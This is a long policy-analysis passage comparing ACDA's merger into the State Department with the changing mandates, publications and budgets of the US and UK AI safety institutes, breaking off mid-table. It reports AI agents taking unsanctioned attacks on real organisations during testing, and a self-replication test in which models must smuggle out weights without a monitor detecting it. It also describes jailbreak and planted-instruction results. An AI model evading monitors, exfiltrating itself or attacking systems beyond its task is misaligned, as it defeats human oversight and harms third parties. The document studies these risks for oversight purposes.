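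The nonproliferation bureau, meanwhile, had too much to do. The three bureaus had about 350 staff between them and often quarrelled over who was in charge. At a 2004 meeting to prepare for a review of the NPT, an under secretary, three assistant secretaries and an ambassador all spoke for the United States. Five years after the merger, State still had not approved text for any of the three bureaus in its Foreign Affairs Manual, which sets out who does what.

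The inspectors blamed the structure. They recommended merging the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus and making the verification bureau a specialized unit that reported directly to the secretary. Some of their findings are awkward for ACDA's defenders. Staff had adjusted to State better than people expected and generally thought the bureaus had enough money. The inspectors also said the merger's designers had drawn the bureaus' boundaries partly to suit particular people and to smooth the transition.

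The Arms Control Association's article argues that the structure was not the problem. By its account, the other two bureaus deliberately intruded on the nonproliferation bureau's work, and Bolton encouraged them because that bureau sometimes disagreed with him. Semmel and his colleagues suspected that the inspectors had reached their conclusion before they started. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since vague boundaries made the quarrels possible and the one official with authority over all three bureaus chose not to stop them.

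### The second merger and its costs

Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice announced in July 2005 that the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus would merge. The verification bureau grew, although the inspectors had wanted to narrow its role. Congress had established that bureau by law, so shrinking it would have required congressional approval, whereas lawmakers generally accepted combining the other two, as the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Political support probably also helped the verification bureau survive, since it was allied with Bolton and Holum called it "the darling of congressional conservatives".

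Bolton's successor as under secretary assigned the merger to a panel of four political appointees, including Semmel. The panel met in secret. Semmel told the senators that its members knew little about the government's personnel systems and excluded the department's personnel specialists from the meetings. The panel chose people other than the bureau's career civil servants as acting heads of five of the new bureau's twelve offices, including those dealing with the NPT and with Iran and North Korea. One official involved told the Washington Post that some career staff had lost influence because others saw them as "disloyal", the same suspicion that motivated Nixon's purge of ACDA in 1973.

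In *State Department* (2009), GAO, Congress's auditor, compared the merger with eight practices it had found in successful reorganizations, such as involving employees and setting measurable goals. State had generally followed one, partly followed two, and not followed the other five. The department had wanted a less top-heavy organization, and it cut senior executives from 27 to 20. But the total number of high-ranking staff rose from 91 to 100, because the grade just below grew by more than the cut.

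The reorganized bureaus lost staff even though their number of posts barely changed, from 440 in 2004 to 434 in 2008. In fiscal 2006, 12 percent of the new bureau's permanent civil servants left, compared with a departmental average of about 8 percent. State officials told GAO that the office overseeing the NPT and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had lost 9 of its 14 staff. Semmel told the U.S. Senate in a written statement that many offices had come to rely on interns, retirees and temporary help.

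State's career system made these losses harder to repair. Many of its best jobs go to Foreign Service officers, diplomats who usually change posts every three years, while most of ACDA's specialists were civil servants who had stayed in one field for decades. Diplomats had little reason to join them. In 2004 and 2005, about 12 percent of Foreign Service officers in the nonproliferation bureau were promoted each year, compared with 40 percent in the bureaus that manage relations with particular regions. Only two officers in the merged bureau were promoted between 2006 and 2008.

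### Sympathetic leaders and the same department

Barack Obama's presidency offers some evidence that an agency absorbed into a department can do important work when the president wants it done. Obama wanted arms control agreements and appointed people who could negotiate them. In 2013, Holum credited Obama's team with major achievements, including the New START treaty with Russia and the toughest sanctions yet on Iran.

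But the old safeguards did not come back. In *Organizing for Arms Control*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Ratz (2013) used case studies and wide-ranging interviews to examine what the government lost when it merged ACDA into the State Department. Ratz found that the top arms control official could rarely give the president or the NSC a view that contradicted the Secretary of State's, and that State was struggling to recruit and keep technical experts. There were fewer senior posts, and more of them went to Foreign Service officers, which "crowded out" the specialists. Ratz concluded that the merger had weakened analysis and decision-making, and recommended a new independent agency.

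GAO's figures support what Ratz found about staff. The finding about access agrees with the testimony of Graham and Wulf, but both had worked at ACDA. Ratz chose cases that showed the agency's value, so the study is better evidence of what ACDA contributed than of how it would have fared after 1999.

Two disputes over US policy toward South Asia show how access to the president can matter. On Pakistan's nuclear programme, the law required ACDA, State and the Defense Department each to give the president a recommendation every year, so ACDA's dissent always reached him. Between 2005 and 2007, State's nonproliferation experts objected to a nuclear cooperation agreement with India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. They lost the argument inside the department, which wanted better relations with India, and they had no separate way to take it to the president. Holum concedes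 that the agreement would almost certainly have gone through anyway, though he thinks Washington might have asked India for more in return.

In 2025 the Trump administration reorganized the State Department again and combined its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus into one. A single assistant secretary now covers most of what three had covered in 2000. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, was not troubled by the merger but was worried about the accompanying job cuts. It argued that money and support for staff mattered more than the number of bureaus. The department dismissed more than 1,300 people that July.

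Holum had argued the opposite in 2005. With fewer assistant secretaries, he wrote, each has less time for any one subject, the secretary hears about that subject less often, and lower-ranking officials deal with foreign governments. Holum is right that rank matters in a department as hierarchical as State. But most of the measurable harm after 2005 came from experts leaving, and a merger that kept them would have done less damage.

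### How far the causes can be separated

ACDA's absorption into the State Department, hostile leaders and the department's personnel practices could each have caused the decline. ACDA and its successors worked under both sympathetic and hostile leaders before and after the merger, so a rough comparison is possible.

| | Leaders who wanted arms control agreements | Leaders who distrusted them |
|---|---|---|
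| Independent agency | 1960s and Carter years: led the American side in talks on the NPT and SALT II | Early 1980s: vacancies and staff losses, largely reversed by 1990 |
| Inside the State Department | 1999–2000: safeguards partly worked; 2009–2013: New START, but no restored access | 2001–2008: idle staff, one bureau lost, experts leaving |

Hostile leadership explains much of the timing of the damage, the worst of which came after 2001. ACDA had suffered in much the same way under Reagan, while it was still independent, so independence does not protect an agency from a president who appoints people opposed to its purpose.

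Absorption better explains why the recovery was incomplete. When ACDA's fortunes improved in the 1980s, it could still use its posts, budget and director's legal rights. After 2006, a sympathetic president inherited a different set of bureaus and an under secretary whose special rights had fallen out of use. Graham had warned of this difference in 2008.

The effect of State's personnel practices is the hardest to isolate, because ACDA's staff came fully under them only because State absorbed the agency. Promotion rates were already low before the second merger, so that merger did not create the problem. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also drew diplomats away from these bureaus. An independent ACDA could have kept rewarding specialists, although it too lost many of its best people after 1994.

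The comparison has serious limits. The end of the Cold War would have reduced the work of any arms control body, whether independent or part of a department, and ACDA was already weak when State absorbed it. Most of the people who describe the lost access worked for ACDA. The inspector general and GAO did not, but they studied management and staffing more than the quality of advice. The evidence is therefore strong that the merged bureaus lost experts, fairly good that their head lost an independent voice, and weak on whether American policy would have turned out differently had ACDA stayed independent.

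### The case for absorption

A small agency can attend every meeting and still have no effect. Semmel told the senators that an official may get "a seat at the table" without anyone there listening. Using White House logs, Graham counted 46 private meetings between Gerard Smith and Nixon in about four years, yet Nixon still shut Smith out of the final SALT bargaining.

A cabinet department has embassies, a large budget and a secretary who sees the president often. If the secretary makes it known that the under secretary speaks for both of them, other departments have to take notice, and Semmel thought this could make up for some of the lost independence. The absorbed nonproliferation bureau still had successes in the Bush years, when nonproliferation was a presidential priority. The inspector general credited it with helping to halt Russian plutonium production and break up the network through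 which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology.

Setting up an independent body also diverts effort from other work at the start. Semmel warned in 2008 that recreating ACDA would be the third major reorganization in ten years, and would take up a new administration's energy just when it was trying to negotiate.

These arguments are weakest when the department and the expert body disagree, which is when a government most needs the expert body's advice. Graham doubted that an official would often vote against the person who writes their performance review.

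### Forms in between

Former officials who thought the merger had failed disagreed about what should replace it. A volunteer task force, whose report Wulf (2008) presented to the Senate, agreed that the State Department needed a bureau focused on arms control and had to replace the experts it had lost. To get arms control views heard at the highest levels of government, some members would have relied on personal relationships, others would have relied on the under secretary's existing legal rights, and still others wanted an independent agency.

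Senators also asked about a semi-autonomous agency inside State, modeled on the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons from within the Energy Department. Wulf thought this would improve on the existing bureaus, but State would still have had a single position at interagency meetings, and the secretary would have chosen it.

In 2013, Holum proposed an independent agency that would borrow administrative services from State or another department. It would have its own relations with Congress and protected funding, so that its host could not "starve it into submission". ACDA had also relied on State for much of its administration, so the protected funding is the important addition. Holum thought State had already had a fair chance to make the 1999 plan work, but that parts of the old ACDA were probably beyond rebuilding, such as its legal office with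 its unmatched records of past negotiations.

Holum suggested that a senior presidential assistant might lead this agency from the White House. In 2005 he had been sceptical of White House "czars", because a coordinator with a few staff can do little while departments control the people and the money. Giving the czar an agency would deal with that objection, but a presidential assistant depends entirely on the president and would find it hard to bring him bad news. White House posts are also easy to neglect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, noted that Congress had required the president to set up an office to coordinate work against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but that the coordinator's post was still empty.

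In *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization*, James Goodby, a former arms control negotiator, and David Koplow, a law professor, suggested considering whether a new Cooperative Threat Reduction Agency should take over some work from the National Nuclear Security Administration and the Defense Department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. With its own laboratories and programmes, such an agency would be much harder to ignore than ACDA was. But the Energy and Defense Departments would fight to keep their programmes, and an agency that also maintained nuclear weapons would be ambivalent about limiting them.

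The idea of an independent agency has lasted. An opinion article in The Hill urged President Biden to bring ACDA back as a "lobby" inside the government for long-term questions, and listed AI among the technologies that might drive a new arms race.

Holum's design suits an AI safety institute better than Goodby and Koplow's. An institute could have its own head and budget while using a larger agency's buildings, payroll and secure computers. The AI equivalent of Goodby and Koplow's larger plan would gather model testing from the Defense and Energy Departments into one body. That would antagonize both departments and could cut testers off from the weapons experts whose knowledge they need.

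### The US institute: between NIST and the White House

The head of the US institute formally reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary, who reports to the president. NIST suits the institute's specialists better than the State Department suited ACDA's, because it is a scientific agency that promotes people for technical work. The institute's researchers therefore do not have to compete with diplomats for senior posts.

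The Commerce Department's wider purpose of helping American business is more of a problem. A finding that a leading American model is dangerous could hurt an important company, much as a finding about Pakistan's bomb hurt relations with Pakistan. The institute's head currently has no legal right to take such a finding beyond the Commerce Secretary.

In 2026 the institute's actual reporting line began to move toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the institute. By October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House to work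 under the two men. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for this. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. All these accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the institute.

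Critics fear that the White House could politicize judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that someone could soften or withhold the institute's findings to please the technology industry. This is hard to check because the institute has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Members of Congress were asking why in August, so the reports stopped before the October plan, though perhaps not before Kratsios and Cairncross became involved. The timing does not show who made the decision or why.

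Supporters of the move hope it will bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The hope for prominence is reasonable, because ACDA had the most influence when a president or Secretary of State was listening, and the institute's findings are more likely to affect decisions if decision-makers see them early. The hope for money is weaker, because the institute's budget still goes through NIST and Congress, and neither White House office controls it.

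An informal arrangement has most of the disadvantages of a White House post and few of the advantages. Officials can give the staff instructions, but the institute's head gains no right to be heard, and the next president can end the arrangement without telling anyone. Moving three senior people would also leave the testers at NIST with less leadership while their acting head has another agency to run.

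The institute would do better to keep its testers and its publication decisions at NIST, and to send its findings to the White House and the Commerce Secretary at the same time. H.R. 9363 would partly achieve this by letting the director write directly to the National Security Council. But the under secretary for arms control had a similar right, which fell into disuse. The yearly recommendation on Pakistan worked better because ACDA's director never had to decide whether the issue was worth a quarrel. Congress could likewise require the institute's head to send the council and the relevant committees an assessment twice a year.

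### The UK institute and the Cabinet Office

Both of the British institute's parent departments have had reasons to promote AI as well as to test it. The science department wanted a larger AI industry. The Cabinet Office, which houses the institute, is now also responsible for the use of AI in public services, so it encourages the rest of the government to use AI systems. A report that a widely used model was unsafe could embarrass the institute's own minister.

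In return, the institute is now closer to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's main job is to settle disagreements between departments, so it is a more natural place for unwelcome advice than a department that sponsors an industry. The directors used that route for their November letter to Burnham, but it depends on the people involved, as Bolton's ties to the vice president's office did.

British departments, like State, also tend to favour generalists and move them often. The Fulton Committee, a government inquiry, criticized the civil service's preference for generalists over specialists in 1968, and later reviews have criticized how often officials change jobs. The institute has so far avoided this by giving senior posts to researchers from AI companies and universities. A Cabinet Office decision to fill those posts with generalists on short rotations would be an early sign of the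 decline that GAO found at State.

The arm's-length body that Kyle promised in 2024 would give the institute more protection, but might move it further from the prime minister. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, a small expert body, already combines independence with a guaranteed hearing. It depends on the Treasury for its funding and much of its information, but a 2011 law requires it to publish economic forecasts at least twice a year, even though chancellors often dislike them. A similar duty to publish an assessment of AI risks would suit the institute, whether or not it stayed in the Cabinet Office.

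## Writing the mandate: safety, security and competitiveness

A mandate sets out what a body must and may do. A broad mandate lets staff keep up with a changing technology, but it also lets a minister redirect them without changing the rules. Both institutes received new remits in 2025. Comparing the new remits with the founding ones, and then with the institutes' published work, shows what changed.

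### The American remit

*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023) gave the institute a few broad tasks. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) gave the renamed institute, CAISI, six tasks that were more specific. The 2025 statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

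| Founding remit, November 2023 | Remit of June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Kept for security and measurement |
| Develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Dropped |
| Provide places for researchers to test for emerging risks and address known impacts | Narrowed to evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
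| Work with universities, companies, other agencies and civil society | Kept for companies and agencies, with no mention of universities or civil society |
| Work with allied countries' institutes | Dropped; the new international task is to resist burdensome foreign regulation and secure American dominance of AI standards |
| No equivalent | Added: assess rival countries' systems, their adoption, and the state of international competition |
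| No equivalent | Added: look for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems |

The most important word in the new remit may be "demonstrable". In 2025 officials could have used it to exclude loss of control, because most of the evidence for that risk came from forecasts and laboratory experiments. That would be harder now. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites disclosures in summer 2026 that systems built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside organisations during testing. The institute could therefore study such behaviour under its present remit, if its superiors agreed.

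Resisting foreign regulation can conflict with testing models. If the institute found a leading American model dangerous, a foreign government could cite the finding to justify the kind of rule the institute is supposed to oppose. Evaluating rivals' models creates no such conflict, provided the institute applies the same tests to everyone.

### The British remit

Britain's founding paper was longer and more specific than the American announcement, so it is easier to see what the UK government left out in 2025. Its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the institute's new name and listed weapons, cyberattacks and crime as the institute's concerns. It did not mention that people might lose control of AI. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) restored the point in a statement to Parliament, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well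 as from people misusing them.

| Founding remit, November 2023 | Remit of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Test whether models help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons | Kept, and given more prominence |
| Test for harm to society, including manipulation, effects on democracy, privacy harms, bias and discrimination | Bias and discrimination dropped; manipulation and wider social risks kept in the research agenda |
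| Test models' safeguards | Kept |
| Test for abilities that might lead to loss of control | Missing from the announcement, restored in Kyle's statement and the research agenda |
| Carry out basic research on AI safety | Kept |
| Share information with other governments, companies, researchers and the public | Kept, with closer ties to the security services |
| No equivalent | Added: a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office on fraud, child sexual abuse and other crimes |

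Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focused on". The founding paper contradicts this, because it listed biased output and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would test for. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in the department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, were dealing with bias. But funding solutions to bias is different from testing the most advanced models for it, so the institute did give up part of its original function.

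The other losses were smaller than the announcement suggested. In May 2025 *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last three cover much of what the founding paper meant by loss of control and harm to society. The institute's mission has also become more general. In 2023 it was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. According to AISI's *AI Security Institute*, the mission is now to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which would cover almost any kind of safety research.

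### What the British institute published

The AI Security Institute's blog lists 25 posts from the year before the renaming and 72 from March 2025 to October 2026. The table groups them by main subject, based on their titles and summaries. Some posts could fit in two rows, so small differences mean little.

| Main subject | February 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
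| Loss of control, including alignment and oversight | 2 | 18 |
| Cyberattack and cyber defence | 1 | 9 |
| Harm to society, including persuasion | 2 | 8 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 6 |
| Crime | 0 | 3 |
| Biology, chemistry and other science | 1 | 2 |
| Methods, tools, partnerships and general news | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

The share of posts about loss of control rose from 8 percent to 25 percent after the institute took "safety" out of its name. The share about harm to society stayed roughly the same, and these posts included studies of AI persuasion, chatbots' answers to voters, and models that flatter their users. None of the earlier posts had bias as its main subject, so on this point Kyle described the institute's published work better than its founding paper did. Two of the nine cyber posts compare Chinese models with Western ones, a subject missing from the earlier list.

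The figures for biology and chemistry are misleading. Several general posts from 2024 covered these subjects alongside others, and the institute withholds details of its work on dual-use science from its research agenda. A low count may reflect caution about publishing material that could help someone make a weapon.

The institute does substantial work on loss of control. One of its early projects after the renaming was a set of 50 tasks measuring whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one task, the system had to smuggle out the file containing a model's learned parameters while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it. A separate team works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. UK AISI wrote in 2025 that the team planned to sketch the argument that a future system is safe, find the gaps, and turn them into well-defined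 problems for researchers in existing fields. It also wrote that no known technique would be reliable once AI passed human-level general ability.

In February 2026 UK AISI announced funding for 60 outside alignment projects, from a fund that had reached £27 million. Its *Our priority research areas* describes the aim as preventing AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", and designing systems that do not attempt them. The wording presents alignment research as security work, but an institute with "safety" in its name would have funded the same research.

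### What the American institute published

The US institute has published fewer evaluations, and their subject has changed more. NIST says the institute's 2024 strategy started from the principle that beneficial AI depends on safety. That year the institute issued draft guidance to help developers manage the risk of misuse and published the tests of American models it ran jointly with Britain. Those tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and the models' ability to write software and do AI research.

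After the renaming, Chinese models became the main subject of its public evaluations. Its September 2025 report compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on it were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey harmful instructions planted by an attacker. Lutnick used the report to argue against relying on foreign AI.

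CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. It called the model the most capable Chinese one at the time of its release, but found it behind the leading American models. It reported on a newer DeepSeek model in May 2026. None of these evaluations was mainly about loss of control or harm to society. CAISI also kept testing American models but published almost none of the results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never required public reporting.

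### The case for a security mandate, and the case against

Supporters of a security mandate think it preserves expertise because governments always fund security. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the US institute's name change as a continuation of its core mission with support from both parties. On this view, the new name is worth accepting to keep a team that would take years to rebuild.

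A security mandate also suits what a public institute does best. According to the British institute's founding paper, only governments can run some national security tests, because these require secret information. Universities and private evaluators can study bias without it.

The same staff can also often work on both security and safety. In 2026 the British institute was running a routine cyber test when its AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report, and in October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on). The test had exposed an alignment failure, which a team of cyber specialists might have discovered but would have been less able to explain.

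Critics think an institute with a security mandate abandons its original function and serves policy. Carvao (2025) interpreted the renaming of the American institute as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Security work also gives officials a ready reason to keep results secret and puts a small institute in competition with intelligence agencies that have far more money and influence.

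A security mandate does not guarantee funding, because an administration that distrusts a body can cut it whatever its subject. Few bodies have a clearer security mandate than the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American civilian networks. Yet the Trump administration cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The White House then proposed cutting the agency's budget by another $700 million.

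### Executive Order 14409 and the halt to publication

Events in June 2026 tested both arguments. Anthropic had recently shown that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, which would help defenders repair systems and attackers break into them. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) gives this as one reason the Trump administration moved away from its hands-off approach. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

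The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government systems, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order ruled out any compulsory licence.

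The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, had only a consulting role, and the order did not mention CAISI. Yet CAISI was the US government's largest source of expertise in testing advanced models, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The security agencies had authority and classified knowledge but less experience with advanced models. The order also provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which agencies would do the technical work.

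A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. CAISI would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources.

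The administration's reported reasons were the need to carry out the new order and a growing fear that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman called the president's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies. There is a reasonable argument for withholding certain details, because a published threshold could reveal what American agencies know about attacking and defending networks, and a detailed test result could show a criminal which model to use. But the instruction reportedly covered all public reports on model reviews. Some officials also complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

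Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and accepted the need to protect critical systems, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the security agencies and, as far as possible, publish its research.

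Budd's letter shows that competition with China can win an institute useful allies. Budd, a Republican senator, defended CAISI against a Republican White House partly because its reports supported American industry. This is some evidence for the supporters' view, but such backing does not protect the institute when its findings embarrass an American company.

### What the US institute has published since

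The halt was incomplete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model available for download at the time, with cyber abilities similar to those of an American model released four months earlier.

UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) later that month. The two institutes had models attack a simulated company network and counted how many steps of the attack each completed. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it access and told it to.

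These reports seem technically sound. The British institute's tests of GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model found them four to seven months behind comparable Western models on cyber tasks, which is consistent with CAISI's figure of four months. The gap had also narrowed since 2025, which does not reflect well on American policy. But an institute can still mislead the public by choosing which accurate reports to release. Both model assessments published in July were of Chinese systems, so readers learned much less about the American models most of them use than about the dangers of foreign ones.

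The institute's other publications since June have been tools and guidance, including DualChem, the chemistry test it developed with Scale AI. FedScoop reported that Scale tried DualChem on about 30 models and found that they usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST's draft on measuring how much help AI gives people, followed in November. These publications help other evaluators do better work, but the public cannot learn from them how a particular American model performed.

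The new classified process is even less open. In September the government released 132 pages of records after the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for them, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group. Taylor, who established CAISI, argues instead for public benchmarks that outsiders can understand and check.

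In the United States, the events of 2026 on balance support the critics of a security mandate more than its supporters. The mandate helped keep the testers employed in 2025, but it did not keep them in charge of cyber testing once the subject became important to the president, and it made secrecy easier to justify. The British experience supports the mandate's supporters more, because the institute there used a security mandate to expand its research on loss of control. The difference is probably due less to the wording of the two mandates than to British ministers who wanted that research and let the institute publish it.

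### Did nonproliferation help ACDA?

After the Cold War, ACDA also moved toward nonproliferation, a subject that politicians cared about more. Its supporters emphasised this work, and Congress put the word "nonproliferation" in the title of the 1994 law.

The emphasis gave supporters an answer to the charge that ACDA was a Cold War relic, and probably made it easier for Clinton to keep the agency in 1993.

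Political interest in nonproliferation helped protect ACDA's work, but it did not save the agency, because the State Department wanted the same work and had plenty of it to do after the merger. Something similar happened to CAISI in 2026, when concern about AI and cyberattacks rose and larger agencies took over part of its field.

The parallel is loose. Nonproliferation had been central to ACDA's work since the 1960s, so emphasising it was hardly mission drift, and the danger had changed. Helms's pressure and the vacant senior posts also contributed more to ACDA's abolition than its choice of subject did, and the agency might have closed sooner if it had talked only about Russian missiles.

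### Wording that protects a core

An institute's protected core should be the work that would stop if the institute dropped it. If it stopped testing for cyber risks, the NSA would still test for them. The Energy Department has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. No American agency has a comparable duty to test whether a model deceives its operators or resists their control, and Executive Order 14409 did not create one. Testing for loss of control therefore needs the most protection, even though it may have the weakest political support when concern fades.

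A short mandate could read:

1. The institute shall test the most advanced AI models for abilities that could help people cause serious harm, for weaknesses in their safeguards, and for behaviour that could defeat human control.
2. The director may add subjects and change the effort given to each, but the institute shall complete work on all three subjects in clause 1 every year.
3. The institute shall apply the same tests, and the same rules on publication, to domestic and foreign models.
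4. The institute shall publish its findings. The director may withhold details that would help someone cause harm, and shall tell the responsible committees of the legislature what the institute has withheld and why.
5. The institute shall not promote the AI industry or lobby other governments on its behalf.

Clause 1 names kinds of danger rather than particular technologies, so it should stay relevant as technology changes. It covers cyberattacks and biological weapons without ranking either above other dangers. It covers harm to society only when the harm is serious, such as mass manipulation, so a government that wanted its institute to test for everyday bias would have to add that.

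Clause 2 would allow most of the changes that Kyle and Lutnick made in 2025. Its weakness is that a hostile director could comply by publishing one thin report a year on loss of control. A requirement to spend a fixed share of the budget on the subject would be harder to evade, but could force the institute to spend money on the wrong problem as AI changed. Requiring the director to publish the number of specialists working on each subject is a reasonable compromise, because outsiders could then see if the effort shrank.

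Clause 4 would be the hardest to pass, since security agencies would say that even a summary can help an enemy. But classified work can still produce methods or findings that can be shared. According to the Asia Society, the Energy Department and Anthropic jointly developed filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers through an industry group. An institute could likewise publish its overall finding and keep the test questions secret.

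The American institute would lose some support under clause 5, because the administration likes it partly for its role in promoting American technology. The institute could keep much of that support by continuing to evaluate Chinese models under clause 3. Another part of the Commerce Department could take over the lobbying.

Until Parliament passes a law, British ministers could put the same wording in a published letter to the institute. A later minister could withdraw the letter, but would have to do so openly.

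### Signs of drift

These signs are more reliable than a change of name:

- **A subject disappears from the published work.** A year without anything on loss of control should prompt questions, although one quiet quarter may mean only that a project is taking longer than planned.
- **The institute publishes evaluations only of rivals' models.** The US institute has shown this sign since mid-2025.
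- **The gap between completed and published evaluations grows.** Outsiders can measure this only if the institute reports how many evaluations it has finished, as NIST did in May 2026.
- **Specialists leave and the institute replaces them with people from another field.** Job advertisements often reveal this before any report does.
- **Other agencies take over the original tasks.** The transfer may be sensible, but someone should check that the new agency has the people to do the work.
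- **Officials stop explaining why they withhold results.** Secrecy about a weapons recipe is easy to justify, whereas secrecy about whether a test took place usually is not.

The only work the British institute has clearly lost so far is bias testing, and it announced that change openly. The American institute shows several of these signs. The most useful evidence that it was recovering would be a published evaluation of a leading American model that the developer would have preferred to keep private.

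## Protecting staff, money and access to models

Even with a sound law and a clear mandate, an institute can decline during a lull in concern about AI risks, without anyone voting to weaken it. Its budget can stay flat while salaries rise, its specialists can leave for AI companies, and developers can start sending it models later than before.

### Budgets and headcounts

Congress gave the US institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the US institute's funding that year at about $15 million, because it was also spending a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund over two years. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requests $27 million, a $16 million increase on a base of $11 million. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give the total as $28 million.

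NIST does not publish a headcount for the institute, but its AI work as a whole had 93 posts in fiscal 2026. The proposed increase would add 34 posts at the institute, 29 of them technical. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American one.

The British figures are clearer. DSIT, the science department that housed the institute until July 2026, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). In its last annual report, DSIT counted more than 100 technical staff at the institute, up from 23 in February 2024 (DSIT, 2026).

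| Institute and financial year | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| US, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan | No official figure |
| US, fiscal 2027 (requested) | $27 million | 34 additional posts |
| UK, 2025/26 | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| UK, each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (planned) | £60 million | No official figure |

The British institute is much richer, but its planned budget falls by 9 percent, from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in 2029/30. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the 2029/30 budget will buy about a sixth less than the 2025/26 budget did.

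### What $10 million, $20 million and $100 million would support

IFP has published enough of its method for anyone to estimate what a given budget would pay for. The estimate here uses these assumptions:

- **Staff:** each employee costs $350,000 a year. This is IFP's figure for a technical expert, a salary of $195,200 multiplied by about 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs.
- **Other overheads:** these add 10 percent to the cost of staff.
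- **Contracts and computing:** outside contracts add 10 percent to that subtotal, and computing adds 8 percent.
- **Support:** the institute has one support employee for every eight technical staff. IFP's range is one for every six to ten.

Each employee therefore costs $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18, or about $454,000 a year. Dividing each budget by that figure gives the number of staff. The last column shows the result if computing adds 30 percent instead of 8.

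| Annual budget | All staff | Technical staff | Computing | Technical staff if computing adds 30 percent |
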